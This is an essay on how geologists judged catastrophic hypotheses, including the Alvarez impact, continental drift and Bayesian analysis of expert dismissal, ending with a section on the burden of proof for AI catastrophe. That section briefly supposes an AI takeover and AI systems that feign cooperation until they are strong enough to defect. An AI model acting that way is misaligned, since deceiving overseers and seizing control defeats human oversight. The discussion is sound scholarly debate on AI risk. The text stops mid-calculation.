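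| Walter Alvarez | Geologist, university professor | The rocks and fossils at Gubbio | Right about the impact |
| Glen Penfield | Geophysicist on an oil-company survey | Magnetic and gravity maps | Right about the crater |
| Richard Firestone | Nuclear chemist at a national laboratory | Metals and particles in sediment | Not accepted |

Firestone worked at the same laboratory as the chemists on the Alvarez team and had similar training, yet most geologists accept the Alvarez asteroid and reject Firestone's comet. Both teams included a geologist, so that does not explain the difference. In *Mass Extinctions Caused by Large Bolide Impacts*, a 1986 talk in Stockholm, Luis Alvarez named the geologist Walter Alvarez among his colleagues in every phase of the work, and Firestone's team included the geologist James Kennett.

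Barringer, Penfield, Luis Alvarez and Firestone each had a kind of evidence that the specialists on the question did not normally collect. This gave them an advantage, but it also made their claims hard to judge.

### Evidence the judges could not check

William Glen followed the extinction debates for a decade and summarised his findings in *Science Observed* (1994). He argues that the impact hypothesis met a cool reception partly because its evidence was "alien to the community charged with its appraisal". Palaeontologists could tell whether a colleague had misidentified a fossil or taken it from the wrong bed, but very few could tell whether a gamma-ray count meant nine parts per billion of iridium. The rest had to trust the chemists or wait for other chemists to repeat the work.

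The newcomers could measure the clay very well but knew little about how fossils come to be where they are. Luis Alvarez argued from statistics that the three-metre gap above Montana's highest dinosaur bones meant little, since fossils scattered at random through the rock would often leave such a gap. The palaeontologist J. David Archibald objected that dinosaur fossils are not scattered at random, because where bones survive depends on how the animals lived and how rivers buried them. Archibald had found a real flaw in the calculation, but later finds showed that Alvarez's conclusion was right.

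Geologists also had a precedent for distrusting physicists. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Geologists and palaeontologists saw evidence of a much longer history in the rocks, but many deferred to him. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Kelvin's calculation left out, among other things, the heat from radioactive decay.

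The extinction of the dinosaurs had attracted an unusual number of outsiders. According to Brysse (2003), in *‘Off-Limits to No One’?*, a history thesis on the dispute, people had proposed hundreds of causes before 1980, some of them absurd, and vertebrate palaeontologists had learned to ignore them until they went away. Ignoring them was a sensible way to save time, but it left the palaeontologists with no way to notice the one proposal that came with a testable measurement.

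### What the polls found

In 1984 Antoni Hoffman and Matthew Nitecki surveyed 627 scientists about the impact: 172 subscribers to the journal *Paleobiology*, 118 British and 113 German palaeontologists, 82 American geophysicists, and 122 Polish and 20 Soviet earth scientists. They published the results in December 1985. In October 1985 the journalist Malcolm Browne asked a similar question about the dinosaurs at the annual meeting of the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology, where 118 of about 300 people replied.

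| Opinion | All 627 in the 1984 survey | The 403 palaeontologists and *Paleobiology* subscribers | Browne's 118 vertebrate palaeontologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impact caused the extinction | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| There was an impact, but something else caused the extinction | 31% | 32% | 43% |
| There was no impact | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| There was no mass extinction | 10% | 12% | 27% |
| None of these answers | 22% | 23% | 15% |

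Brysse calculated the figures for the 1984 survey from the percentages that Hoffman and Nitecki gave for each group. James Powell put support for the impact as the cause at 24 per cent. He may have left out the people who chose none of the four answers. Leaving them out would raise Brysse's figure to about 21 per cent.

Palaeontologists in general were not much more sceptical than everyone else. Subtracting them from the total leaves 224 geophysicists and other earth scientists, of whom about 21 per cent thought an impact had caused the extinctions. Four years after the iridium paper, then, most people in neighbouring fields had not accepted the full hypothesis. Vertebrate palaeontologists were more sceptical, but mainly about the effects of the impact. About 47 per cent of them accepted that an impact had occurred, almost exactly the same share as in the larger survey.

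Later polls suggest that palaeontologists responded to evidence. In late 1996, after geologists had identified the Chicxulub crater, the engineer Cyril Galvin polled scientists at four meetings in Washington. All 12 palaeontologists who replied accepted that a significant impact had occurred; six said it had killed the dinosaurs and four said it had not. In Brysse's survey of 25 vertebrate palaeontologists, completed in 2003, 18 attributed the extinction to gradual changes on Earth followed by an impact, and 5 thought the impact alone was enough. Both samples are tiny and self-selected.

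### Glen's findings

Glen found sharp differences between specialties. Almost all vertebrate palaeontologists opposed the idea that an impact caused the extinctions, while specialists in plankton with chalky shells mostly favoured it. Geochemists, planetary geologists and crater researchers were sympathetic to it from the beginning. Most volcanologists did not accept the rival volcanic hypothesis. Both hypotheses had come from outsiders, so no one could have chosen between them by trusting outsiders.

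The plankton specialists knew their field's complications as well as anyone, and many accepted the impact early. Glen thought palaeontologists judged the extinction by what had happened to their own group of fossils, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the dinosaurs had done as badly as any group and their specialists were the most opposed. The quality of the fossil record probably mattered more. A small sample of sea-floor sediment can contain hundreds of plankton shells, so a sudden disappearance is easy to see. Dale Russell, a dinosaur specialist who supported the impact, said collectors had found only 311 skeletal fragments of dinosaurs worldwide from the last nine million years of the Cretaceous. Archibald, who opposed it, also warned that only one region had a good record of vertebrates up to the boundary.

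However, Glen found that the hypothesis a scientist had chosen, whichever it was, predicted how they weighed the evidence better than their specialty did. Of the scientists he examined who had published or supported other explanations for the extinction, all but one opposed the impact hypothesis when the Alvarez team proposed it. Early supporters of the hypothesis had commitments too. Russell had previously blamed a supernova for the extinction. Stephen Jay Gould, who believed that evolution happens in bursts, told Glen that he and David Raup had had "predisposing biases" in favour of the impact.

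Such a correlation need not mean that anyone was unreasonable. People who already have good evidence for a hypothesis should be slower to accept a measurement that conflicts with it, and people may choose a hypothesis because of how they weigh the evidence. Glen also observed practices that are harder to excuse. Arguments on both sides almost always relied on some outdated data or left out contrary evidence, and nobody gave opposing views equal space. Most scientists could not keep up with the literature, so they relied on one or a few senior figures in each camp to interpret it.

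### The specialists' defence

William Clemens, a specialist in fossil mammals at Berkeley, the Alvarezes' university, was the most persistent critic of the impact hypothesis among vertebrate palaeontologists. He divided it into three claims: something had struck the Earth, it had killed the sea creatures, and it had killed the land animals. He thought the iridium supported only the first. He wanted to establish which land animals had died before trying to explain what had killed them.

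Clemens found that 57 per cent of the genera of land and freshwater vertebrates in the Hell Creek rocks of Montana had died out. All the dinosaurs and flying reptiles were gone, along with three-quarters of the marsupials, but most of the other small mammals and reptiles had survived. A few months of darkness seemed to him too simple a cause for such an uneven result.

This was a fair challenge, but Clemens also set a test that the impact hypothesis could not have passed, whatever bones were found in Montana. He defined a catastrophic extinction as one that took no more than 100 years, roughly the lifespan of the longest-lived dinosaur. Yet he admitted that the effects of an impact might last longer, and that the fossil record could not separate events even thousands of years apart.

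Clemens was right that the pattern of survival needed explaining, but the explanation turned out to favour the impact. In 1990 Archibald and Laurie Bryant calculated that about 53 per cent of vertebrate species at Hell Creek had survived, which they thought was too many for an impact as severe as its supporters described. Two years later the palaeontologists Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky removed a correction for rare species and counted the animals by habitat. They found that about 90 per cent of freshwater species had survived, but only 12 per cent of land species. Many freshwater animals feed on dead plant matter that washes into rivers, so they could have lived through a period when plants stopped growing, while land animals that depended on fresh plants could not.

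Vertebrate palaeontologists also denied that uniformitarian doctrine had prejudiced them. Archibald called the accusation a straw man, because geologists no longer held the nineteenth-century version of the doctrine. Olsen (1986) likewise wrote in *Impact Theory* that most geologists and biologists had never denied that catastrophes played a role in the history of life. He explained that the new theory went further by making impacts the cause of some of the most obvious patterns in that history. The sceptics have been mostly right about this larger claim, which has held up for only one of the great extinctions.

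### "Stamp collectors"

Luis Alvarez had little patience with this. He compared palaeontologists to stamp collectors, a remark that NCSE, an American science-education group, reprinted. The ammonite specialist Peter Ward recalled that Alvarez had also called Clemens "generally incompetent".

The effect of these insults is hard to measure. Several writers reported that opponents of the impact hypothesis had trouble publishing papers, winning grants and even getting jobs, though one of those writers, Charles Officer, was himself a leading opponent. The volumes from the main conferences show more clearly how little attention vertebrate fossils received. The volume from the 1988 meeting at Snowbird has 58 articles, 25 about impacts and 2 about vertebrate fossils. The volume from the next meeting, in 1994, has 39, with 23 about impacts and 2 about vertebrates. Few vertebrate palaeontologists were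 working on the extinction anyway, so the insults cannot fully explain the small number of articles, but they gave the others little reason to start.

The remark about stamp collectors was also wrong about the science. Collecting and counting fossils showed that the freshwater animals had survived, and more collecting narrowed the gap in Montana. Glen credits opponents of the impact hypothesis with a good deal of progress, because their attacks on accepted methods forced both sides to date and sample the boundary more finely.

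### The comparison with continental drift

Continental drift is probably the most famous case of geologists rejecting an outsider, although it was not a catastrophic hypothesis. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. American geologists firmly rejected the idea in the 1920s, and most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s.

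NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* gives the familiar account that most of the attacks were on Wegener himself, as an outsider who threatened the foundations of geology. Some critics did object to him as an outsider. Charles Schuchert of Yale, the leading historical geologist in America, complained that a stranger to the facts was drawing general conclusions from them. But Frank Taylor, an American geologist, had published a similar theory in 1910, and most of his colleagues ignored it.

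Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, points out that European geologists were more receptive to drift than American geologists. Wegener's profession cannot explain the difference, because both groups were judging the work of a meteorologist. She also notes that by the late 1920s people associated drift as much with John Joly and Arthur Holmes, who were established earth scientists, as with Wegener. She thinks being an outsider can even be an advantage.

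The other usual explanation for American geologists' rejection of drift is uniformitarianism. Dresow questioned it in an April 2025 essay, *Why the Yanks whiffed on drift... was uniformitarianism to blame?* His later work finds that uniformitarianism was a minority position in America at the time. He records that the Yale geologist Joseph Barrell criticised it as early as 1917 for ignoring "age-long rhythms" in the Earth's history. If most leading theorists did not hold the doctrine, it can hardly explain why nearly all of them rejected drift.

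Some historians have instead given much of the credit to a symposium that American petroleum geologists held in 1926. But *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the case made there against Wegener was weak and that Americans had already discussed drift extensively.

Oreskes looks instead at how particular Americans worked. William Bowie, who ran surveys of the Earth's shape and gravity, relied on a model in which mountains stand high because their rock is less dense than the rock under the plains. Drift fitted this model badly, because continents that collide should build mountains by thickening the crust. Schuchert did think drift conflicted with uniformitarianism, which for him was a way of doing geology. He was not objecting that nobody could see a continent move. His view is compatible with Dresow's finding that few Americans accepted uniformitarianism as a theory of the Earth.

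Gould argues in *The Validation of Continental Drift* that the direct evidence from rocks on land was as good when geologists rejected drift as when they accepted it. The new evidence came from the sea floor, where geophysicists showed in the 1960s that crust forms along ridges and spreads outwards. Geophysicists had earlier been among the strongest opponents of drift, arguing that continents could not plough through the ocean floor. They were right about that and Wegener was wrong, because the continents move as parts of larger plates that also carry the sea floor. The geologist Derek Ager, who remembered geologists being enthusiastic about drift when geophysicists called it impossible, complained that the geophysicists now claimed "all the glory".

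## How much does a list of vindicated heretics prove?

Lists of people whom experts dismissed and who turned out to be right usually begin with Galileo, and often include Alfred Wegener, J Harlen Bretz and Luis Alvarez. People generally cite these lists to defend another claim that experts are dismissing now. Whether a list supports that claim depends on how many dismissed claims were wrong and how much more often experts dismiss false claims than true ones.

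### The Galileo gambit

The Galileo gambit is the fallacy of treating rejection by experts as a sign that one is right. Logically Fallacious' *Galileo Fallacy*, an online reference entry, breaks it into steps, roughly as follows:

1. Someone makes claim X, and people ridicule it.
2. People once ridiculed claim Y, which turned out to be right.
3. Therefore X is true, or at least deserves more belief.

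The fact that experts wrongly rejected some hypotheses clearly doesn't show that another rejected hypothesis is true. The gravel bars in Washington State are good evidence for Bretz's flood but no evidence for Velikovsky's account of Venus. *The Galileo Gambit* (Richard, 2026) quotes Carl Sagan's reply that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown. The astrophysicist Mario Livio made the same point to Scientific American about people who reject the consensus on climate and compare themselves to Galileo.

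Galileo is also a poor example of someone whom scientists wrongly ignored. The Church convicted him on the authority of revelation, but his fellow astronomers had a scientific objection, as The NESS, a sceptics' blog, points out. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift over the year, and nobody could see a shift. It was too small for the instruments of the time, and astronomers did not measure it until the 1830s. Like Bretz's critics, who asked where the water had come from, Galileo's fellow astronomers had a good reason for doubt that later evidence removed.

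The weaker conclusion, that X deserves more belief, is harder to dismiss. It might be true if experts had a bad enough record.

### The failures nobody listed

The list of vindicated heretics cannot show how often dismissed hypotheses turn out to be true, because people compile it by looking for the ones that did. Drawing conclusions from cases chosen for their outcome is called selection bias. The list would look much the same whether one dismissed hypothesis in two was true or one in a thousand. To find the rate, someone would have to count the failures too, and failures are hard to find. William Hobbs, for example, had to print his glacial theory of the scablands privately after two societies refused it.

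Nobody seems to have made such a count for geology as a whole. The closest is Brysse's estimate that people had proposed hundreds of causes for the dinosaurs' extinction before 1980. Only one of them now has wide support as the main cause, a success rate well under 1 per cent. This rate makes heretics look worse than they are, because many of the proposals did not involve a catastrophe, and most had to be wrong since they all competed to explain one event.

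A 1925 talk by William Morris Davis contains a better sample, though a tiny one. In the printed version, Davis (1926), in *The Value of Outrageous Geological Hypotheses*, listed six ideas that had once outraged geologists:

- Fossils are the remains of ancient life.
- Strata high in the mountains contain sea creatures.
- Mountains wear down to lowlands.
- There was an ice age.
- Humans have lived on the Earth for a long time.
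- Later species evolved from earlier ones.

All six had won acceptance, which is why he could use them. He then named four ideas that geologists still found outrageous, and he could not know what would become of these. They were Wegener's theory of wandering continents, John Joly's theory that heat builds up beneath the crust and periodically breaks out, and the ideas that the Earth is slowly heating itself by compression and that its interior is expanding.

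Geologists now accept only one of the four ideas Davis chose in advance, that the continents move, and they have replaced Wegener's mechanism for it. By contrast, all six of the ideas he chose in hindsight had succeeded. He picked the four because he thought they deserved calm attention, so outrageous ideas in general have probably succeeded less often.

A proper count would work like the second half of Davis's list. Someone could take every hypothesis of a sudden event that one journal published in a decade and follow each to the present, though this would still miss the hypotheses that editors rejected.

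### What a dismissal is worth

Without a count, we can still work out how much a dismissal should matter for any given record. Bayes' rule in odds form is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 5 per cent of catastrophic hypotheses are true, and that experts dismiss 60 per cent of the true ones and 95 per cent of the false ones. Before anyone asks the experts, the odds are

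0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

The likelihood ratio for a dismissal compares how often experts dismiss true and false hypotheses:

0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63

Multiplying these gives odds of about 0.033, or a probability of about 3 per cent. The same calculation for 2,000 imaginary hypotheses shows why this is so easy to miss:

| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismiss it | 60 | 1,805 | 3% |
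| Experts do not dismiss it | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| All hypotheses | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |

These experts dismiss most of the catastrophic hypotheses that are true. A historian could fill a book with the 60 true hypotheses they dismissed, and every chapter could be accurate. But they also dismissed 1,805 false ones, which nobody has written a book about, so the next hypothesis they dismiss would have only a 3 per cent chance of being true.

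A dismissal counts in a hypothesis's favour only if experts dismiss true hypotheses more often than false ones. Suppose they dismissed every true hypothesis and 95 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so a dismissal would raise the probability that a hypothesis is true from 5 per cent to about 5.2 per cent. If experts dismiss false hypotheses at that rate, a dismissal cannot raise the probability further, because they already dismiss every true one.

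However, dismissal is also weak evidence against a hypothesis. In the example it lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, and good physical evidence can easily outweigh it. Suppose someone then finds a trace that is 100 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 0.033 to 3.3, and the probability rises from 3 per cent to about 77 per cent.

This calculation works only if the trace is new. If the experts had already considered it when they dismissed the hypothesis, the calculation counts it twice. A ratio of 100 is also hard to achieve, because the trace might appear without any catastrophe, through contamination, a laboratory mistake or some ordinary process nobody has thought of. If that happens in one sample out of twenty, the ratio cannot be more than 20, even if a real catastrophe would certainly leave the trace. The probability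 would then reach only 40 per cent. This is why it mattered so much that other laboratories could not consistently find the markers of the supposed Younger Dryas comet.

### What "extraordinary" should mean

Sagan also popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule gives this a precise meaning. To make someone 95 per cent sure of a hypothesis, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 19 if the hypothesis began at even odds, 361 if it began at 5 per cent, and about 19 million if it began at one in a million. So the saying is right in that the same evidence can be enough for one claim and far too little for another.

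But extraordinary evidence can look unremarkable. A few parts per billion of iridium and the last ring of a dead cedar were powerful evidence because each would have been very surprising if the hypothesis it supported were false.

The saying also leaves open which claims are extraordinary. People tend to use the word for anything they have never seen, when they should ask how often it happens. By the Alvarez team's estimate, an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 100 million years. The chance of at least one such impact in 500 million years is

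1 − e^(−5) ≈ 0.993

so it would have been extraordinary to claim that there had been none. The Alvarez team needed strong evidence mainly for the date. The chance that a large asteroid would arrive in any particular 100,000 years, such as those around the end of the Cretaceous, is only about one in a thousand.

### How one trace can decide

The philosopher Carol Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, answers critics who say that historical scientists cannot really test their hypotheses because they cannot repeat past events. She argues that these scientists have an advantage over experimenters, because most events leave many different effects and researchers need only a few of them to work out what happened. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, broken rock, cooled magma and a crater. Geologists can be confident that an enormous eruption took place at Yellowstone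 2.1 million years ago, although much of the debris has gone. Predicting the next eruption of Vesuvius is much harder, because the eruption depends on many conditions that nobody fully understands.

Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination. Cleland traces it to physics. Ash from a volcano never goes back in, and ripples spread outwards from a stone dropped in a pond but do not return to the centre. The present therefore contains records of the past but not of the future.

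On her account, researchers begin with a puzzling set of traces, propose rival explanations, and then look for a smoking gun to decide between them. In the end-Cretaceous case, the iridium reduced a long list of possible causes to two, an asteroid and volcanoes, and shocked quartz then favoured the asteroid. The iridium did not disprove the disease hypothesis, but palaeontologists stopped taking it seriously because disease could not explain the clay, whereas an asteroid or volcanoes could.

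Cleland adds that a trace is a smoking gun only in combination with the rest of the evidence. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio depends on which rival hypotheses are still plausible. Geologists could use shocked quartz to distinguish an asteroid impact from a volcanic eruption, but they could not determine from the quartz alone what had killed the dinosaurs.

Cleland is less convincing about prediction, which she thinks plays only a small part in historical science. She argues that predictions about the distant past are usually too vague to fail. If nobody had found a crater, supporters of the impact hypothesis could have said that it had formed on sea floor that was later subducted. But Bretz's crucial test of 1925 could have failed, and so could the tree-ring test of the Cascadia earthquake's date. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, objects that Cleland defines prediction too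 narrowly, and these cases support him.

Turner also points out that some questions about the past have no smoking gun. For example, animals that appear just after a mass extinction tend to be smaller than those before it, but palaeontologists can see this only as a pattern across huge numbers of fossils. Smoking guns are therefore better suited to showing that one asteroid struck than to showing that impacts cause extinctions in general.

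### When the traces are gone

In earlier work, Turner had argued that traces decay so badly that some facts about the past, such as the colours of dinosaurs, are lost for good. In 2010 researchers reported preserved pigment granules in feathered dinosaurs from China and used them to reconstruct the animals' colours. Cleland likes this example because it shows that nobody can safely say which traces will never turn up. But the fossils were exceptionally well preserved, and most dinosaurs left no such fossils.

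In *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, the philosopher Adrian Currie doubts that a single trace of the past often settles a dispute, because every interpretation of a trace relies on further assumptions that might be wrong. He argues that researchers can partly make up for lost traces by checking whether their conclusions about different past events fit together. For example, the bones of sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, show that they grew very fast, which suggests that they were warm-blooded. A warm-blooded animal that large would have needed a vast amount of food, so evidence of how sauropods fed is also evidence about whether they were warm-blooded.

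The same kind of reasoning supports the Missoula floods, where the size of the lake fits the flow estimated far downstream. Currie's own geological example is less decisive. The ancestors of today's animals had to survive the snowball glaciations, and he takes this as a reason to think the Earth did not freeze completely. But those ancestors might have survived in pools of meltwater on the ice.

Teru Miyake makes the most important objection in a review of Currie's book *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*. Currie shows that a coherent picture of the past can provide evidence, but not how strong that evidence is. People can also make a picture coherent themselves, as supporters of the Younger Dryas comet hypothesis did when they used the markers to help date the layers that contained them.

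Turner's pessimism gives heretics one fair complaint, which is that some of them may be right about events that left no surviving trace and will never be able to prove it. If the traces would have vanished anyway, failing to find them is hardly evidence against the hypothesis. But the failure isn't evidence for the hypothesis either, so the hypothesis remains about as probable as it was before the search.

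### A hearing for outrageous ideas

Davis used the same kind of list as the Galileo gambit, but to make a different argument. He complained that geologists' meetings had become polite and dull, and feared that the science would stagnate. Since the great advances of the past had all offended accepted opinion, he expected future ones to do so too. He was probably right that most great advances begin as outrageous ideas, but the gambit works only if most outrageous ideas become great advances.

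He asked his colleagues to consider an outrageous hypothesis, without having to believe it, for long enough to work out what would have to be true for it to be reasonable. He also wanted them to state their own unproved assumptions often. He noted that a geologist who records a ridge of sandstone may have seen a hundredth of its surface and inferred the rest.

In 1928 Bretz took up Davis's phrase and admitted that his flood might be one of geology's extravagant ideas. As Baker recounts, Bretz thought such ideas were worse than outrageous hypotheses, because they come from faulty observation and "lead nowhere".

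Thomas Chamberlin had described another safeguard in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* in 1890. He wrote that people who think of an explanation soon develop a "parental affection" for it. They notice the facts that suit it and overlook the others, usually without meaning to. His remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation at once, so that the investigator has no favourite. The right answer might also combine several of them. Chamberlin thought that rivers, glaciers and the sinking of the crust had all helped to form the Great Lakes basins, and that geologists who studied only one cause would never find out how much each had contributed.

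The method also helps in applying Bayes' rule, because estimating how probable a trace would be if a hypothesis were false requires considering what else might have produced it. Heretics need to consider alternatives as much as their critics do. Daniel Barringer, for example, was too attached to his idea of buried iron. Bretz, who had studied under Chamberlin, took more care. When he returned to the scablands in 1952, he worked with two colleagues, partly to guard against what Chamberlin had called a ruling theory.

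Chamberlin's method has limits, though. Grove Karl Gilbert very carefully compared an impact with a steam explosion and still chose wrongly, because he had not considered that a meteorite could mostly destroy itself. Chamberlin's own mistaken theory of worldwide upheavals became almost a ruling theory in American geology.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. The years of acceptance are approximate, since geologists did not all change their minds at once.

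| Hypothesis | Proposed | Main objection | Decisive trace | Accepted | Later revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact at Meteor Crater | 1891 | No large mass of iron under the crater | Coesite | 1960 | The impact destroyed most of the meteorite |
| Missoula floods | 1923 | No known source of water | Giant ripples | 1965 | About a hundred floods, not one |
| Tropical glaciers and a frozen Earth | 1964 and 1992 | Unreliable magnetism; a frozen planet would never thaw | Magnetism in folded layers; matching dates | 2000s for tropical ice | The ocean may not have frozen completely |
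| Drying of the Mediterranean | 1970 | A shallow basin seemed more likely | Deeply eroded surfaces; chlorine in the salt | 1970s for the salt crisis; the size of the fall is in dispute | Much of the salt probably formed in a full sea |
| End-Cretaceous impact | 1980 | Species seemed to die out gradually; no crater | Shocked quartz and Chicxulub | Early 1990s for the impact | Rock dust may not have been the main cause of darkness |
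| Great earthquakes in Cascadia | 1984 | None on record; the plates might slip smoothly | Drowned marshes and tree rings | Mid-1990s | Magnitude probably about 9, larger than many expected |
| Younger Dryas comet | 2007 | Other laboratories could not consistently find the markers | None | Not accepted | Supporters widened the date and changed the type of event |

The table doesn't show how often heretics are right, because it includes cases for being well known or instructive. It is more useful for showing when geologists changed their minds. Supporters of an impact at Meteor Crater waited almost seventy years for acceptance, while those of the end-Cretaceous impact waited little more than ten. In both cases, acceptance came soon after geologists found the decisive physical trace. The Missoula floods are the main exception. Joseph Pardee described the ripples in Montana in 1940, but some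 geologists resisted the flood hypothesis for decades afterward.

How long vindication took therefore depended a good deal on technology. Nobody in 1891 knew of coesite, and Bretz's ripples were hard to recognise without aerial photographs. A hypothesis can be true long before anyone can show it, and until then its supporters look much like the supporters of a false one.

Every accepted hypothesis was revised. People who cite Bretz as a heretic who was right usually mean the flood, and forget that his critics were right to doubt the first two sources he proposed for the water. This matters when someone uses his case to defend every part of a new hypothesis, including its mechanism and predicted effects.

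### Errors in a known direction

The best argument for citing vindicated heretics is that their cases can reveal a mistake experts tend to make. Other people can then correct for it, as they would for a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms low. The geological cases suggest that experts tend to underestimate rare, large events because they judge what the Earth can do from what people have seen it do.

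This argument does not need a selected list. The largest earthquake in a short record cannot exceed the largest possible one, so anyone who treats the record as the limit will be either right or too low. Sumatra and north-eastern Japan have both had much larger earthquakes since Heaton and Kanamori compared their records in 1984.

Correcting for the mistake makes a dismissal less informative. Suppose that, because of it, the experts in the example dismiss 90 per cent of true catastrophic hypotheses instead of 60. A dismissal then lowers the probability only from 5 per cent to 4.7, which makes it almost worthless as evidence against the hypothesis, but it still isn't evidence for it. Geologists have to judge the hypothesis by the traces of the event and by better estimates of how often such events happen.

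The direction of the error has also changed over time. Davis noted that geologists first imagined the crumpling of mountain strata as violently rapid, and later realised that it could be slow. William Buckland, James Dwight Dana and Chamberlin, all leading geologists of their day, believed in great floods or upheavals that had not happened. Someone who cites Bretz against today's experts therefore has to show that those experts share the habit that misled his critics, for example that they treat the largest event on record as the largest possible.

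## What burden of evidence do these cases suggest for claims of AI catastrophe?

Some researchers think that future artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Others think there is almost no evidence for this. Because no such disaster has happened, much of the argument is about the burden of proof, that is, whether the people who predict a disaster must show that it is likely or the people who call the technology safe must show that it is unlikely.

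*Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with historical cases. It cites Cortés and the Aztecs, the East India Company, and rats on oceanic islands as precedents for an AI takeover. Asteroids also come up in arguments about AI, usually as an example of a danger that scientists understand well. The comparisons below with particular geological disputes, such as those over the scablands and Cascadia, are this report's interpretations, not those of the AI researchers whose work it discusses.

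These comparisons are limited mainly because geologists studied traces of events that had already happened, and a future AI catastrophe has left none. Anyone who insists on decisive evidence may have to wait for the catastrophe itself. Researchers can look only for precursors, such as a capability the catastrophe would require or a mechanism that could cause it. Precursors are weaker evidence, because the conditions for a disaster can all be present without a disaster following. Cascadia is a partial exception because geologists forecast a future earthquake there, but they based the forecast on past ones.

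### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because companies have to turn a new method into a reliable product and then reorganise their work around it. They also distinguish what a system can do from its power, which depends on the access people give it. They call a catastrophe from misaligned AI, a system with goals its makers did not intend, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero.

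History gives this position a good deal of support, since people have feared many inventions and none has ended humanity. Those who expect AI to break the pattern usually answer that it is different in kind. They may be right, but this answer can be used to dismiss almost any evidence. They can say that a superintelligence would find a way round slow experiments or legal approval, and that present systems that behave well are not the systems in question. Supporters of the Younger Dryas comet hypothesis defended it in much the same way when they suggested that an unknown type of object had hit the Earth.

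Predictions of this kind also rely heavily on pure reasoning. Economists still disagree about how much the internet has added to economic growth, even though they have records of what happened. Someone who predicts the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built by reasoning from the concept of intelligence should expect to do worse.

But the lack of a precedent is good evidence against a catastrophe only if we would expect to have seen one by now. Nobody had recorded a great earthquake in Cascadia, because the written record was shorter than the gap between earthquakes. Electricity could not do people's thinking for them, so we can learn little from its history about a machine that might. "Continuity" can also mean either that AI's abilities will grow steadily or that their effects on the world will be slow and manageable, and a finding can be evidence against the first without being evidence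 against the second.

### The case for a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a catastrophic risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) responds to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas in which the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

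Price's main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on what is acceptable. By that standard, a developer who is 99 per cent sure that a system will not destroy humanity is accepting a 1 per cent risk, which is 100,000 times too high.

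The aviation figure is hard to use in practice. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so they can measure a rate of one in 10 million, but nobody could measure a rate that low for a new technology. Price's more general point still holds. He takes no side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and his bar is for taking the risk seriously, which is much lower than the bar for believing the disaster will happen.

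Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, shift the burden by asking sceptics to explain how humanity survives. They find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that have dangerous goals.

Humanity needs only one of these to work. If each has an even chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is

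0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. To bring it below one in a thousand, each would need a chance of at least 82 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show what an optimist has to defend. Cappelen and his co-authors think that nobody could reasonably be confident enough in these stories to rule out a significant risk. A sceptic can reply that the same sum requires four separate failures before the disaster happens. Both descriptions are accurate, so the arithmetic alone cannot settle who has the burden.

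Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers don't design a modern AI system's goals but adjust billions of numbers until its outputs look right, without knowing what it will pursue once it is far more capable than they are. On this account, humanity would not survive its first serious mistake with a superintelligence. The argument is a good reason to demand evidence from developers, but the book's title states its conclusion as a near certainty, which needs far more evidence to support it than Price's principle does.

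Another reason to put some of the burden on AI developers is that they are making the thing whose safety is in dispute. We normally expect the builders of bridges and aircraft to show that their products are safe. This reason has no parallel in the geological cases, because Bretz's critics and others like them were arguing about past natural events.

### Can present evidence fix a probability?

A third position is that present evidence cannot determine the chance of catastrophe, although both sides often argue as if enough evidence would reveal it. In this argument, a probability is "canonical" if scientists with different but reasonable starting points would converge on it as they gathered data. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical because astronomers agree about gravity and each new sighting narrows the range of possible orbits.

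One account of AI holds that systems will seem cooperative until they are strong enough to stop cooperating. Another holds that engineering, law and competition will keep them under control. Both predict another year without a catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio between them after such a year is about 1, and nobody has a reason to change their mind.

The effect on the final number can be large. Suppose that catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance under the dangerous account and a 0.1 per cent chance under the safe one. If w is the probability that someone gives to the dangerous account, the overall chance of catastrophe is

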